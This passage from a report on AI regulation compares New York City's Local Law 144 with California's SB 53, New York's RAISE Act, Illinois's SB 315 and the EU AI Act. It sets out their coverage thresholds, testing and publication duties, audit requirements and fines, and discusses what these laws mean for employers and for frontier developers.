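The case for mandates is stronger in industries with established regulators. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners in regulated fields reported more awareness of fairness and more formal procedures, though their testing was often improvised. Regulation may not explain all of the difference, since banks also have older compliance departments and more money than most employers. But a bank expects its regulator to ask for the test results and understand them, while employers in New York City had no reason to expect either.

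The low number of audits is only weak evidence against the externality explanation. Local Law 144 allowed the city to fine employers, but the city hardly ever did, so the share of the harm that employers bore barely changed.

### Laws for the largest AI developers

The new frontier AI laws cover the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models rather than the companies that use them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

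New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must publish a safety framework and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general set up an AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

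Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it adds a requirement that large frontier developers undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses one.

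| Law | Who it covers | Required testing | Required publication | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employers that rely mainly on a hiring tool | Impact ratios, every year | Summary of the audit | Independent auditor, city department |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Risk assessments that the developer designs | Framework and summary of assessments | State attorney general, no required audit |
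| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Set by the developer's framework | Framework | State regulators, no required audit |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Set by the developer's framework | Framework | Independent auditor every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Developers of models above about 10²⁵ operations | Model evaluations, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour | Summary of training data | European Commission |

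A frontier developer will find it harder than an employer to argue that the law doesn't apply. An employer can argue that it is outside New York City's law by giving a recruiter's opinion more weight, but the frontier laws depend on computing operations and a $500 million revenue threshold, both of which a regulator can check. There are also few enough frontier developers that a small office could read everything they publish, which New York City's department couldn't do for every employer in the city.

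The state laws are less strict about what counts as adequate testing. A company that must follow its own framework has some reason to keep it vague. Developers of AI agents were already publishing frameworks more often than test results, so requiring frameworks may change little. California's required summaries could change more, because they must include some information about the developer's findings. The Illinois audits could help, but if auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a weak framework will pass easily.

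The size of the fines also matters. The RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of the three state laws applies to most practitioners. SB 53 doesn't require a clinic that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model to publish a framework or test the chatbot. The law is also about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A wrong dose given to one patient is far below that threshold. The clinic may still benefit if the developer makes the model safer, but the developer's tests won't cover the clinic's instructions, tools and patients.

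The EU AI Act is broader, with separate rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and education. A company that builds a hiring tool must manage its risks, test it, and design it to keep automatic logs, which are a basic form of tracing. Most of these companies will check their own compliance instead of using an independent auditor. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

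The Act also gives the main testing duties to the company that builds the tool, while Local Law 144 gives them to the employer, which usually rents the software and can't see the model or its training data. The builder can much more easily find out why women get lower scores and fix the problem for all its customers at once.
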